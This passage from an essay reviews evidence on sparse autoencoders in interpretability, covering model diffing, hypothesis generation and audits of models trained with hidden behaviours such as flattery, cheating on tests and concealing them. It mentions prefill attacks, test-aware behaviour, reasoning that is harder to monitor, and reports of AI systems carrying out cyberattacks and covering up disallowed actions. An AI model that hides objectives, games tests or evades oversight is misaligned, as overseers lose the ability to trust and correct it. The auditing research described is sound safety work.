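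Jiang and colleagues also hid ten texts with odd correlations, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the correlations, while a language model that read the same texts in ten different orders only sometimes found them.

Two of the paper's authors, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, had also signed the DeepMind announcement. Nanda and Arthur Conmy, another signatory, then helped to test the comparison method against a better baseline. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe the differences between pairs of answers, grouped similar descriptions, and summarized each group as a hypothesis. They also changed the scoring. Suppose a hypothesis applies to a share f of the answer pairs and names the right model in a share a of those. The difference in frequency between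 the models is then

af − (1 − a)f = f(2a − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10 percent of pairs and is always right gets the same combined score, 0.1, as one that applies to every pair and is right 55 percent of the time. The combined score, which earlier work had used, doesn't distinguish these cases, so Kempf and colleagues reported the fraction of pairs a hypothesis applies to (f) and its accuracy on those pairs (a) separately.

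In three comparisons between models, the two methods did about equally well on both measures and on how interesting their hypotheses were. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract. For example, when a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language model's hypothesis was about tables, while the SAE method's was about vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language model found that a model finetuned on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method found that researchers had trained another model to assume its user was female, because that assumption hardly showed in the answers. The study's five measures did not include cost, so SAEs may still be the better choice for someone who makes many comparisons and can reuse the same latents.

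### Finding a hidden objective

Auditing is closer to the original hopes for SAEs. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers. Four teams then tried to find the objective, and three succeeded. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts this among the successes of SAEs, but notes in a footnote that the teams' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to searching the data by meaning. An auditor of a real model might not have such documents.

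One exercise with four teams cannot show how much each tool contributed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set up a repeatable test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model in 16 runs per set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

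With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Adding the best tool raised the rate to 58.0 percent. That tool used a second language model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With one such model, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs without extra tools, and in eight with an SAE, whose latents pointed it towards AI governance. But three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes, and two of them needed no access to the model's activations.

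The results may understate what SAEs can do for a more skilled user. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The SAE came from the original Llama, so it may also have lacked latents for whatever the extra training added. Still, the same investigator used the other tools.

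### Generating hypotheses

Among the successes, the one in hypothesis generation has the most detailed comparison. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. They trained a small SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize whole texts, and selected the latents that best predicted the outcome. A language model then described each one. One resulting hypothesis was that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised or shocked.

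The method depends on both the latent and its description. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts that have a feature and texts that do not. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues proved that

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

where δ measures the mismatch between the texts that fit the description and those that activate the latent. For rare features, δ is roughly 1 minus the lower of two shares: the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description, and the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent. If a latent goes with a 20-point difference in clicks and both shares are 95 percent, the described feature must go with a difference of about 15 points or more.

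The researchers had each method produce 20 hypotheses for three real datasets, then tested the hypotheses on held-out texts. The table shows how many were statistically significant and what each method cost to run on the speeches. BERTopic groups embeddings into topics, NLParam trains a network and has a language model describe its features, and HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses directly.

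| Method | Clicks on headlines | Ratings in restaurant reviews | Party of speakers in Congress | Cost on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

The SAE method produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, while the next-best method produced 24. Its lead was largest on the headlines and smallest on the restaurant reviews. BERTopic was the simplest and cheapest alternative, but a stripped-down version of the SAE method did better at about the same cost.

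A list of phrases from an earlier study of congressional speeches predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised this to 0.74.

Newer methods for generating hypotheses have since overtaken the SAE method. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses and tests them by writing code. It improved on earlier methods, including the SAE method, by 6 to 17 percent. It can also test ideas that no feature of a single text expresses, such as how a comment ranks within its thread. In *HypoForge* (2026), even a simple request to a language model did better than the SAE method. Without worked examples, the model had a hit rate of 0.516 against a set of reference hypotheses, compared with 0.208 for the SAE method.

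The language model may have done well because it already knew some of the reference hypotheses, in which case the test partly measured recall. In both papers the SAE method was the baseline, so the researchers had more reason to tune their own system. The same concern about unequal effort applies when SAE researchers choose weak baselines.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues explain these mixed results by arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a concept and uses it, while in hypothesis generation the researcher is looking for the concept. They call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have said in advance that it would answer the question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

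Their other main example comes from work at Anthropic by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). A model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Further experiments that changed the model's activations supported this. A probe might have detected the same plan, but only if somebody had thought of training one for rabbits. (The features came from a close relative of the SAE.)

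Peng and colleagues also give a reason why the flaws of SAEs should matter less in discovery. If a latent for surprise misses many surprising headlines, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher looking for hypotheses only needs the latent to suggest the idea of surprise. They can then label the headlines for surprise another way and check whether surprise predicts clicks.

This works well against false leads, but it does not help with omissions. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, the concept never reaches the list, so nobody checks it. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their evaluation, where they could judge the differences a method reported but not detect the ones it missed. In a safety audit, missing a danger may matter more than following several false leads.

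One of the two objections Peng and colleagues discuss is that, even if the distinction holds, the important problems involve known concepts, since developers often know which behaviours they want to detect or prevent. They reply with a list of open questions in auditing, medicine and social science, such as which features of a patient's records predict an illness. These examples show that discovery has many uses, but not that it matters most for AI safety.

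The other objection is that the distinction is too sharp, because SAEs sometimes do well with known concepts. Better selection of latents improved steering, and the DeepMind team cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data. Marks's example of removing gender from a classifier without gender labels also involves a known concept. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful for such tasks. In their 2025 title, as cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), they advised using SAEs "not to act on known concepts", but they dropped those words from the 2026 title.

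A more serious problem is that the studies differ in more than the type of task. The large negative studies compared SAEs with supervised probes, finetuning or prompts, which are all strong methods. Movva and colleagues trained their SAE on the texts under investigation and compared it with other ways of producing hypotheses. The strength of the baselines may therefore explain the results just as well as the type of task does. The later discovery studies support this explanation. When Kempf and colleagues improved the baseline, the SAE's advantage largely disappeared, and in AuditBench several other tools did better than SAEs.

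The distinction still helps us decide what a failure counts against. The DeepMind team reached a similar view in its December 2025 retrospective. It called SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but thought that a researcher who already knows what to study would do better to build a dataset for it.

### A worked example

Failures and successes can together support a narrower claim, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose SAEs are either transformative, useful only in one niche (discovery), or useless. The table gives the probability of each possibility before any results, and the probability of two kinds of result if that possibility is true.

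| | Transformative | Useful in a niche | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of failing a known-concept task | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Chance of succeeding at a discovery task | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of the observed result if that hypothesis were true, then divide by the total. After one failure on a known-concept task, the products are 0.12 for transformative, 0.40 for useful in a niche, and 0.19 for useless. Dividing each by their total, 0.71, gives new probabilities of about 17, 56, and 27 percent.

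For four independent failures, we multiply by the chance of failure four times. The probabilities become about 2 percent that SAEs are transformative, 55 percent that they are useful in a niche, and 43 percent that they are useless. The niche probability is higher than at the start. A niche tool would usually fail these tasks too, so the failures do little to distinguish it from a useless one.

If an SAE now succeeds at a discovery task, the probabilities change to about 4, 90 and 6 percent. With these numbers, the success multiplies the odds of "useful in a niche" against "useless" by 0.6/0.05, or 12. Each known-concept failure divides those odds by only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, so it would take more than 14 such failures to cancel one success at discovery.

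Together, the four failures and the success make it likely that SAEs are useful for discovery and unlikely that they are useful for everything, which supports narrowing the claims made for them. The failures alone might lead someone to drop SAEs, and the success alone might make them seem transformative. The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion but gave no probabilities.

### Shared flaws and unpublished failures

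The calculation treats the four failures as independent, but real studies rarely are. If one shared flaw caused all four, they count as a single failure, and the probabilities stay at 17, 56 and 27 percent.

The failures that influenced the DeepMind team overlapped in people and tools. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both probing studies, and Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the announcement. Both probing studies and AxBench used SAEs from Gemma Scope, so a fault in that collection could have affected all three. But the study of 113 datasets repeated its central tests on Llama, and AxBench came from a different group and measured a different skill. Together, the four failures are probably stronger evidence than one independent failure but weaker than four. If they count as two, the invented probabilities become 9, 58 and 33 percent.

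Studies can also depend on each other because they use the same benchmark. Chanin found two of the tests in SAEBench so unreliable that he advised against using them. If ten papers reached the same conclusion from those two tests, their agreement would add little support for it.

The positive results overlap too. Peng and Movva led both the position paper and the hypothesis-generation study that is one of its two main examples. Jiang and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both used an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the same layer of Llama 3.3 70B. A better SAE might have changed the results of both studies.

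Unpublished failures weaken the evidence in another way. Suppose several groups try SAEs on discovery tasks, and readers hear about it only if at least one succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success and there are n independent attempts, the chance that readers hear of a success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed in one attempt, its chance of at least one apparent success is 23 percent in five independent attempts and 64 percent in twenty. A published success is therefore much weaker evidence if there may also have been many failed attempts. A weak baseline also weakens the evidence, because even a useless method may beat it.

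The next table shows the invented example under these conditions. Every row includes four failures on known concepts and a reported success at discovery.

| Condition | Transformative | Useful in a niche | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results independent and published | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| The failures share one flaw and count as one | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| Five groups tried discovery, and readers hear only that somebody succeeded | 3% | 82% | 15% |
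| Twenty groups tried discovery, and readers hear only that somebody succeeded | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| The baseline is so weak that a useless method succeeds half the time | 3% | 58% | 39% |

"Useful in a niche" is the most likely possibility in every row, but the main alternative changes. If the failures share a flaw, the main risk of narrowing the claims is giving up too much. If many discovery attempts went unpublished or the baseline was weak, the main risk is that people keep working on a useless method. Nobody knows how many discovery attempts with SAEs have gone unpublished. Readers can check the baselines, though, and the ones that Kempf and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues used are good reasons to take the last row seriously.

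### When narrowing is legitimate

Supporters can narrow a claim after the fact to fit whichever studies succeeded. With only a few studies, some difference between the successes and the failures will often turn up by luck. Suppose there are six studies, and a coin toss decides whether each of 30 unrelated traits is present in each study. Any one trait has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the successes perfectly from the failures, and the chance that at least one of the 30 does is about 61 percent.

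Supporters should state the narrower claim before they see the results meant to test it. Movva and colleagues' study helped inspire the claim that SAEs can discover unknown concepts, so it cannot also serve as an independent test. Three studies that came after Peng and colleagues first published the claim in 2025 are a fairer test. Jiang and colleagues found an advantage for SAEs, Kempf and colleagues found that SAEs performed about as well as other methods on a similar task, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAEs added little. These results support the claim that SAEs can discover unknown concepts, but not the stronger claim that they are generally better at it than other methods.

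The narrower claim also needs its own baseline, such as clustering, searching the data or asking a language model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing something new only when they fail.

Researchers can also test discovery where they already know the answers. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with images. It withheld the labels for known object categories while training an SAE, then measured how many of those categories the SAE's latents recovered. Unlike a list of successful discoveries, this test also shows what the SAE missed. The paper compared the SAE with several other unsupervised methods. Clustering and principal components scored well on standard measures, though the SAE's concepts were more visually consistent. A form of matrix factorization was also competitive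 with the SAE.

Finally, a narrowed claim has to be useful as well as true. For SAEs, the narrowed claim is that they can produce a first list of ideas from a large body of text with fairly little effort, which a researcher then has to check by other means. That could be valuable to a political scientist with more than 100,000 speeches to analyse, but it is much less useful to a safety team that needs to know whether the list has left out something dangerous.

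## What it costs to keep a method alive, and how long it is given

A tool that gives researchers a useful first list of ideas may still be the wrong thing for a particular team to work on next year. DeepMind's team gave roughly this reason for its own decision, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that SAEs "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". That judgement depends on what SAE research costs and what the same people and computers could do instead, which experiments on SAEs don't measure.

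### What SAE research uses up

Compute is the easiest cost to count. DeepMind reported that training the first Gemma Scope collection, in 2024, took over 20 percent of the compute that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and that the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. A rough price for the training follows in three steps:

- GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is about 6.3 × 10²².
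- A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 175,000 hours.
- At a rental price of $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the bill is $210,000 to $350,000.

This leaves out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations, storing them, and repeating failed runs. The sum is small for Google, perhaps what it spends on one researcher in a year, but few university groups could afford it. The same money would also train an enormous number of linear probes, if the labels were available.

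SAEs have to be trained again for each new model, because an SAE describes the activations of one model at one place in the network. When Google moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, anyone who wanted to study the new models with SAEs needed new ones. Probes need retraining too, but that takes little compute.

Researchers' time is scarcer than compute at a large company, and the DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of that year. Complicated methods also keep taking time after they work. The team found that each extra layer of complexity adds another setting to choose, more code and more places for bugs, and that this matters most on the largest models, where every experiment is slow.

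Third, work on SAEs kept people from doing other research. The DeepMind team thought it had become much easier to have a large impact by studying models that reason at length than by studying SAEs, partly because fewer people had explored reasoning models. Cammarata, who doubts that networks need untangling at all, suggests that the field missed much more. In his account, it began by studying a network's own neurons and circuits, and turned to decompositions such as SAEs only when that seemed hopeless. If he is right, several years of work on SAEs replaced direct study that would have gone faster, though nobody could have quantified that loss in 2023.

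### What a team loses by stopping

A team that gives up a method loses some of its skill, lets its tools go out of date, and may lose people who wanted to work on that method. DeepMind's team argued that the loss of skill is smaller than it looks, because much of what interpretability researchers know applies elsewhere. These researchers have practice testing rival explanations of confusing behaviour, and the team thought that designing a careful experiment on activations is fairly similar to working out which small edit to a prompt would distinguish two hypotheses.

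That argument covers general skills, but knowledge specific to SAEs is easier to lose. Somebody has to know which settings produce SAE latents that are active on almost every text, and how to fix the problem. Papers usually describe the recipe that worked and include little about those that failed, so a new group would probably have to repeat some of the failures. Students also tend to learn the methods their supervisors use, so after a few years without SAE projects, few people would be able to supervise one.

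There seems to be no published estimate of what it costs to restart an alignment method after a gap. The question matters because it determines how much a field should pay to avoid the gap. Suppose that keeping a method usable costs m person-years annually, that restarting it from nothing would cost R, and that after T years there is a chance q that somebody will want it again. Ignoring any use people get from it in the meantime, maintenance is worth paying for when

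mT < qR

Suppose maintaining a method takes a quarter of a person-year annually for four years, or 1 person-year in total, and restarting it would take 3. Maintenance is then worthwhile as long as the chance that somebody will want the method again is above one third. A method with some proven uses easily meets this condition. One that has failed at everything is less likely to, and the field may do better to let the skill go and accept the risk of having to rebuild it.

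### Releasing SAEs without researching them

Google DeepMind scaled back its SAE research without stopping it. In December 2025, nine months after announcing that it was deprioritizing this research, the team released a second, larger collection of SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on tools like SAEs is no longer a priority, and adds that the team hopes others will find the collection useful. The collection covers every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes some dictionaries with a million latents. It also contains transcoders, which researchers use to trace how one feature leads to another.

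The release took a lot of compute and storage. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. That is about five times as much data as the first collection required. The team saved research effort by using existing designs, including a training method that reduces feature absorption, a known defect in which a specific latent takes over cases that a more general latent should also cover.

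Maintenance of this kind can still improve the implementation that everybody else uses. Finetuning SAEs on conversations had helped in the probing experiment of March 2025, and the new collection includes a conversational version of every SAE trained on a base model. But a release cannot settle open questions about the method. The recommended setting for most users is 30 to 60 active latents per token, and the largest standard setting is 90 to 150. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had estimated that the best number was around 200 for two smaller models, and it would take more research to find out whether that estimate applies to the new SAEs.

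Outside demand prompted the release. *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), cites "a surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models carry out complicated tasks. One company can pay for the training once so that every other group doesn't have to. ARENA, a training course for people entering alignment research, planned to switch its exercises to the new SAEs, which also helps keep the skill alive. As with the first collection, though, studies that use the new one will share its flaws.

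Anthropic kept some SAE research going through its fellows programme, which supports people on temporary research projects. In June 2026, three fellows contributed a report on a new variety of SAE to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, and wrote that SAEs had become "a valuable tool". A project for a few fellows costs a company much less than a commitment from its main interpretability team, and is enough to find out whether an idea deserves more work.

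### Why the first team can be right to leave and the last one wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody proposes a repair to SAEs. It would take 2 person-years, has a 10 percent chance of working, and would be worth 40 units if it did. The expected return is

0.1 × 40 / 2 = 2 units per person-year

A newer line of research yields 3 units per person-year for the first team that takes it up. That team should leave SAEs, even if it accepts the whole case for the repair. But the first teams take the best problems, so once many have moved, another team adds only 1 unit per person-year. If only one team is still working on SAEs at that point, it should stay, because by moving it would give up 2 units per person-year to gain 1.

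The example extends to a whole field. Suppose there are eleven teams, each with 2 person-years available. The first team to move to the new line adds 3 units per person-year, and each later team adds 0.2 less than the one before, down to 1 for the eleventh. Each team that stays tries a different repair, with a 10 percent chance of success. The first success is worth 40 units and further successes add nothing, so if s teams stay, the expected value of their work is 40(1 − 0.9ˢ).

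| Teams still on SAEs | Value from SAEs | Value from the new line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 27.4 | 0 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 36.8 | 47.6 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |

The best division leaves three teams on SAEs. If those three also leave, the field has overcorrected and loses 3.6 units, compared with about 20 if no team had ever moved. With these numbers, overcorrecting is much better than never reacting to bad results. Different numbers could reverse this. If the repair were worth 200 units, for example, the field would lose far more when the last few teams left.

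In his 1990 paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members between rival methods when each method's chance of success depends on how many people work on it. If every scientist picks the method that looks best on the evidence, they will all pick the same one, and the community will have no other method to fall back on if it fails. In the example, every team that compares 3 with 2 will leave, because 3 is correct for the first team and nobody has told the others that it no longer applies to them.

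Kitcher suggested that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants credit may prefer a small chance of being the one who makes a neglected method work to a small share in a crowded success. How well this works depends on how people share the credit. Suppose the teams in each line divide the credit for its total value equally. When nine teams have moved and two remain, each of the two can expect 3.8 units of credit by staying and 4.2 by moving, so one moves. The last team would get 4 either way. Ambition therefore leaves one team on SAEs, or none, when three would be best. Latecomers to the new line get part of the credit for results that the earlier teams would have produced without them, so moving looks better to them than it is for the field.

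The example also depends heavily on the guess that a repair has a 10 percent chance of working. If the first team thinks the chance is above 15 percent, it should stay, because the return would exceed 3. The last team should stay unless it thinks the chance is below 5 percent. No experiment on SAEs so far can distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 15 percent chance, so reasonable teams will disagree about when to leave. That disagreement may be useful, since it stops them from all leaving at once.

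### Judging a method by proxy tasks

The hardest part of a calculation in "units of value" is deciding what a method is supposed to achieve and by when. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out DeepMind's answer. The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to turn out well for people. Nobody can experiment on such a system yet, so the team picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards that goal.

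One of the team's North Stars is to stop models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The proxy task is to take a current model that recognizes tests and see whether an intervention suppresses the resulting change in behaviour. The team checks a proxy by asking whether success would convince the researcher that they had got closer to the North Star. If not, the researcher should choose another task.

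The team arrived at this through its work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. It found designs that scored better and confirmed that SAEs still worked on much larger models. But it could not say what an improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great result but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a somewhat smaller error would let people do. In the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation.

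The team learned more once it tried to use SAEs for specific tasks. The poor results on probing and unlearning, together with the discoveries SAEs had made possible, gave it a sense of what they were good for. It doubted it could have reached any confident conclusion without such tasks. It said it was still excited about SAE research aimed at a task like finding evidence that a model is scheming, though it thought plenty of people were already doing that.

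The team wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It especially values work that would be ready in two to five years, because it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive by then. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would still want frequent feedback, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, which people take faster when they can measure them.

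Exploratory work has much tighter limits. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, and advises extending that period no more than once if no proxy task has turned up. It accepts that some research, such as developing new architectures, needs longer. These limits apply to single ideas within a method, but the team gave SAEs as a whole more than a year.

The ten-year horizon had little to do with the decision on SAEs. Their first major results on language models date from 2023, so they were nowhere near that limit in 2025. The team chose other work over SAEs because it expected more progress per person from that work.

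### Can researchers game the proxies?

The team itself raised the first objection, which is that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it (Goodhart's law). Its example is a lie detector that only works when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie that a model had planned more carefully. The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways their proxy could diverge from the real goal, and change the proxy when they find one. This advice is sensible but hard to follow in the case that matters most, where the real goal involves future systems and nobody can check whether the proxy still matches it.

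In a prefill attack, a tester writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well on current models, but a commenter on the post worried that it may do so only because they haven't learned to resist it. The commenter suggested testing methods on models that researchers had taught about such attacks. The same concern applies to AuditBench, where the best tool wrote openings for the target model to continue. If later models learn to resist such prompting, a ranking of tools based on today's models may not hold for them.

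Still, the alternative to a proxy task was reconstruction error, which is also a proxy rather than a direct measure of the goal. It is a worse one, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that it can favour an incorrect dictionary over the correct one. The objection is a good reason to use several proxies and to revisit old verdicts when models change, but not to go back to measures with no connection to any use.

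The DeepMind post reports a milder disagreement from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful during the research. In one project that his team supported, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a model's "assistant" character consists of, without a clear goal. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then turned the finding into measurable tasks, such as making the model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team agreed that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a proxy task, but attributed its success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubted that most researchers could count on either.

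### Does understanding pay late?

David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, objected to the emphasis on practical results. Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, described how Venetian glassmakers were grinding fine glass into spectacle lenses by 1600. In 1609 Galileo heard of a Dutch spyglass, built his own, and showed the Venetian senators ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for hours. They doubled his salary. Then he pointed the instrument at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people a similar chance to study what thinking is, and that they should take it even if nothing practical follows.

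The story is a good argument for curiosity but a weaker one for patience. Galileo saw the moons within about a year of hearing about the spyglass. People had also already used the instrument to look at distant ships, and anyone could check what it showed by waiting for the ships to arrive. A telescope that showed ships less clearly than the naked eye would have been a poor guide to Jupiter. When a reader pointed out that Galileo had hoped to shed light on the dispute about whether the Earth moves, Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the text.

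Part of this disagreement is about the goal. Bau thinks helping people learn from AI systems is a more important purpose of interpretability than catching deceptive AI, and he also wants to understand thinking for its own sake. By those standards, an SAE that revealed something true and unexpected about a model would succeed even if a linear probe were the better detector. Two people can therefore accept the same evidence about SAEs and reach different decisions without either being wrong about the method.

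A commenter on the DeepMind post made a stronger version of the argument about late payoffs. The commenter wrote that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Newton and Darwin could not have done it, the commenter argued, and limiting themselves to plans that would work within ten years would have made things worse. But people remember the curiosity-driven projects that succeeded, and to know how much patience is worth, one would also need to count the ones that failed.

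The DeepMind team conceded that the most valuable insights may come from undirected exploration, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team wants some fraction of the field to work that way, but claims that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should lean towards practical work. As with SAEs, this is a judgement about how many people are working on each kind of research, and the team admitted it was hard to tell whether the more ambitious work was really overcrowded.

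Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the attempt to understand networks completely. Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so knowledge specific to current ones may soon be worthless. He also argues that someone who understands why a safety technique works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. He compares practical methods to changing a program's settings until a bug goes away, which fixes the problem without revealing when it will return.

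Gao also denies that ambitious research lacks feedback. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of whether an explanation is complete, but researchers can use weaker measures and move to stricter ones as techniques improve. To show progress, he compares a well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour with his own group's recent work. The earlier explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, parts of a network that move information between tokens, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The newer explanations account for behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because Gao's group trained its models to be easy to understand, whereas the 2022 study explained an ordinary one.

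Gao mostly defends the goal of complete understanding, and his argument gives only limited support to SAEs. His main evidence comes from a different method, and his list of future directions includes SAEs only in a modified form. Someone could accept his whole argument, keep working towards complete understanding, and still drop SAEs because another method looks better.

### Whether four years is long enough

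SAE research on language models is about four years old, counting from the first small experiments in late 2022. DeepMind cut back after little more than two years, far less time than Prout's hypothesis was given. A commenter on Gao's post proposed a more generous test that counts a research direction as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited today.

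Years are a poor measure of how thoroughly a method has been tried. Five people working for 20 years put in as many person-years as a hundred people working for one. SAEs got a lot of attention in a short time, so they have been tried more thoroughly than their age suggests. But effort cannot completely replace time, because some ideas come only after people have digested earlier results. The work on choosing latents by their effects appeared after the DeepMind team had made its decision.

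How long a method deserves also depends on when people need the answer. In the earlier example, a repair to SAEs returned 2 units per person-year. Suppose the repair would take six years to become useful and would be worth nothing if dangerous AI systems arrived first. Two people who agree about SAEs but disagree about AI timelines should then value the repair differently. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance of having six years should value it at 1.8 units, and someone who sees a 30 percent chance should value it at 0.6. If the alternative produces results immediately but is so crowded that another team would add only 1 unit, the first person should keep the last team on SAEs and the second should move it to the alternative.

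So there is no fixed number of years after which it is reasonable to give up on a method. A laboratory that hopes to make AI safe within five years may have to drop methods that a university department should keep. Outsiders who copy the laboratory's decision also adopt its deadline.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

The December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team shows priorities shifting mainly because other work had become more urgent. Lindsey writes that the team moved towards near-term safety work over the previous year. The team kept some basic science, including studies of how models think and how training generalizes.

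Lindsey's first reason is that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. People had to find out why, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The second reason is that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

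Lindsey's reasons differ in emphasis from those DeepMind's team gave a year earlier. DeepMind's team also pointed to new opportunities in more capable models, but it said it was disappointed by how little ambitious interpretability had achieved. Lindsey's case rests largely on present needs, which would have justified moving people even if the older research had been going well. In terms of the invented example, the return on the alternative had gone up, whether or not the return on SAEs had gone down.

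The same developments could even make SAEs more valuable. If models reveal less of their reasoning in what they write, auditors will depend more on methods that read activations, and the tools that outperform SAEs by questioning a model may lose some of their advantage. Linear probes would benefit at least as much wherever people know what to look for. But auditors would also have fewer hints about what to look for, which strengthens the case for continuing some SAE research.

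## Why research communities overshoot

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had their own reasons for moving people away from SAEs. Other teams then planned their work knowing what the large laboratories had chosen. If each team treats that choice as further evidence, the field can move further than the original results justify, even if nobody has reasoned badly. The same process can also draw too many people into a method. Critics have accused the field of both mistakes with SAEs.

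### Two charges of overcorrection

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso complains that people have become too negative about SAEs and gives reasons to think the evidence is less bad than they believe. He writes that SAEs "kind of work now". A good portion of latents make sense to a reader, though many don't. An SAE that reconstructs activations poorly can still help trace how a model reaches an answer, because the researcher can add a term containing everything the SAE missed. If that term matters for the answer, the researcher knows not to trust the SAE there. He thinks Heap and colleagues' results on random models mostly show a weakness in automatic descriptions, which should improve as language models do.

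Garriga-Alonso has a stake in the method, since he studies SAEs with Chanin. He says he missed the peak of enthusiasm in 2024 and so avoided the disappointment. His arguments are reasons to keep working on SAEs, but they don't show how far other people's opinions have fallen. He judges that from conversations and doesn't say how many there were.

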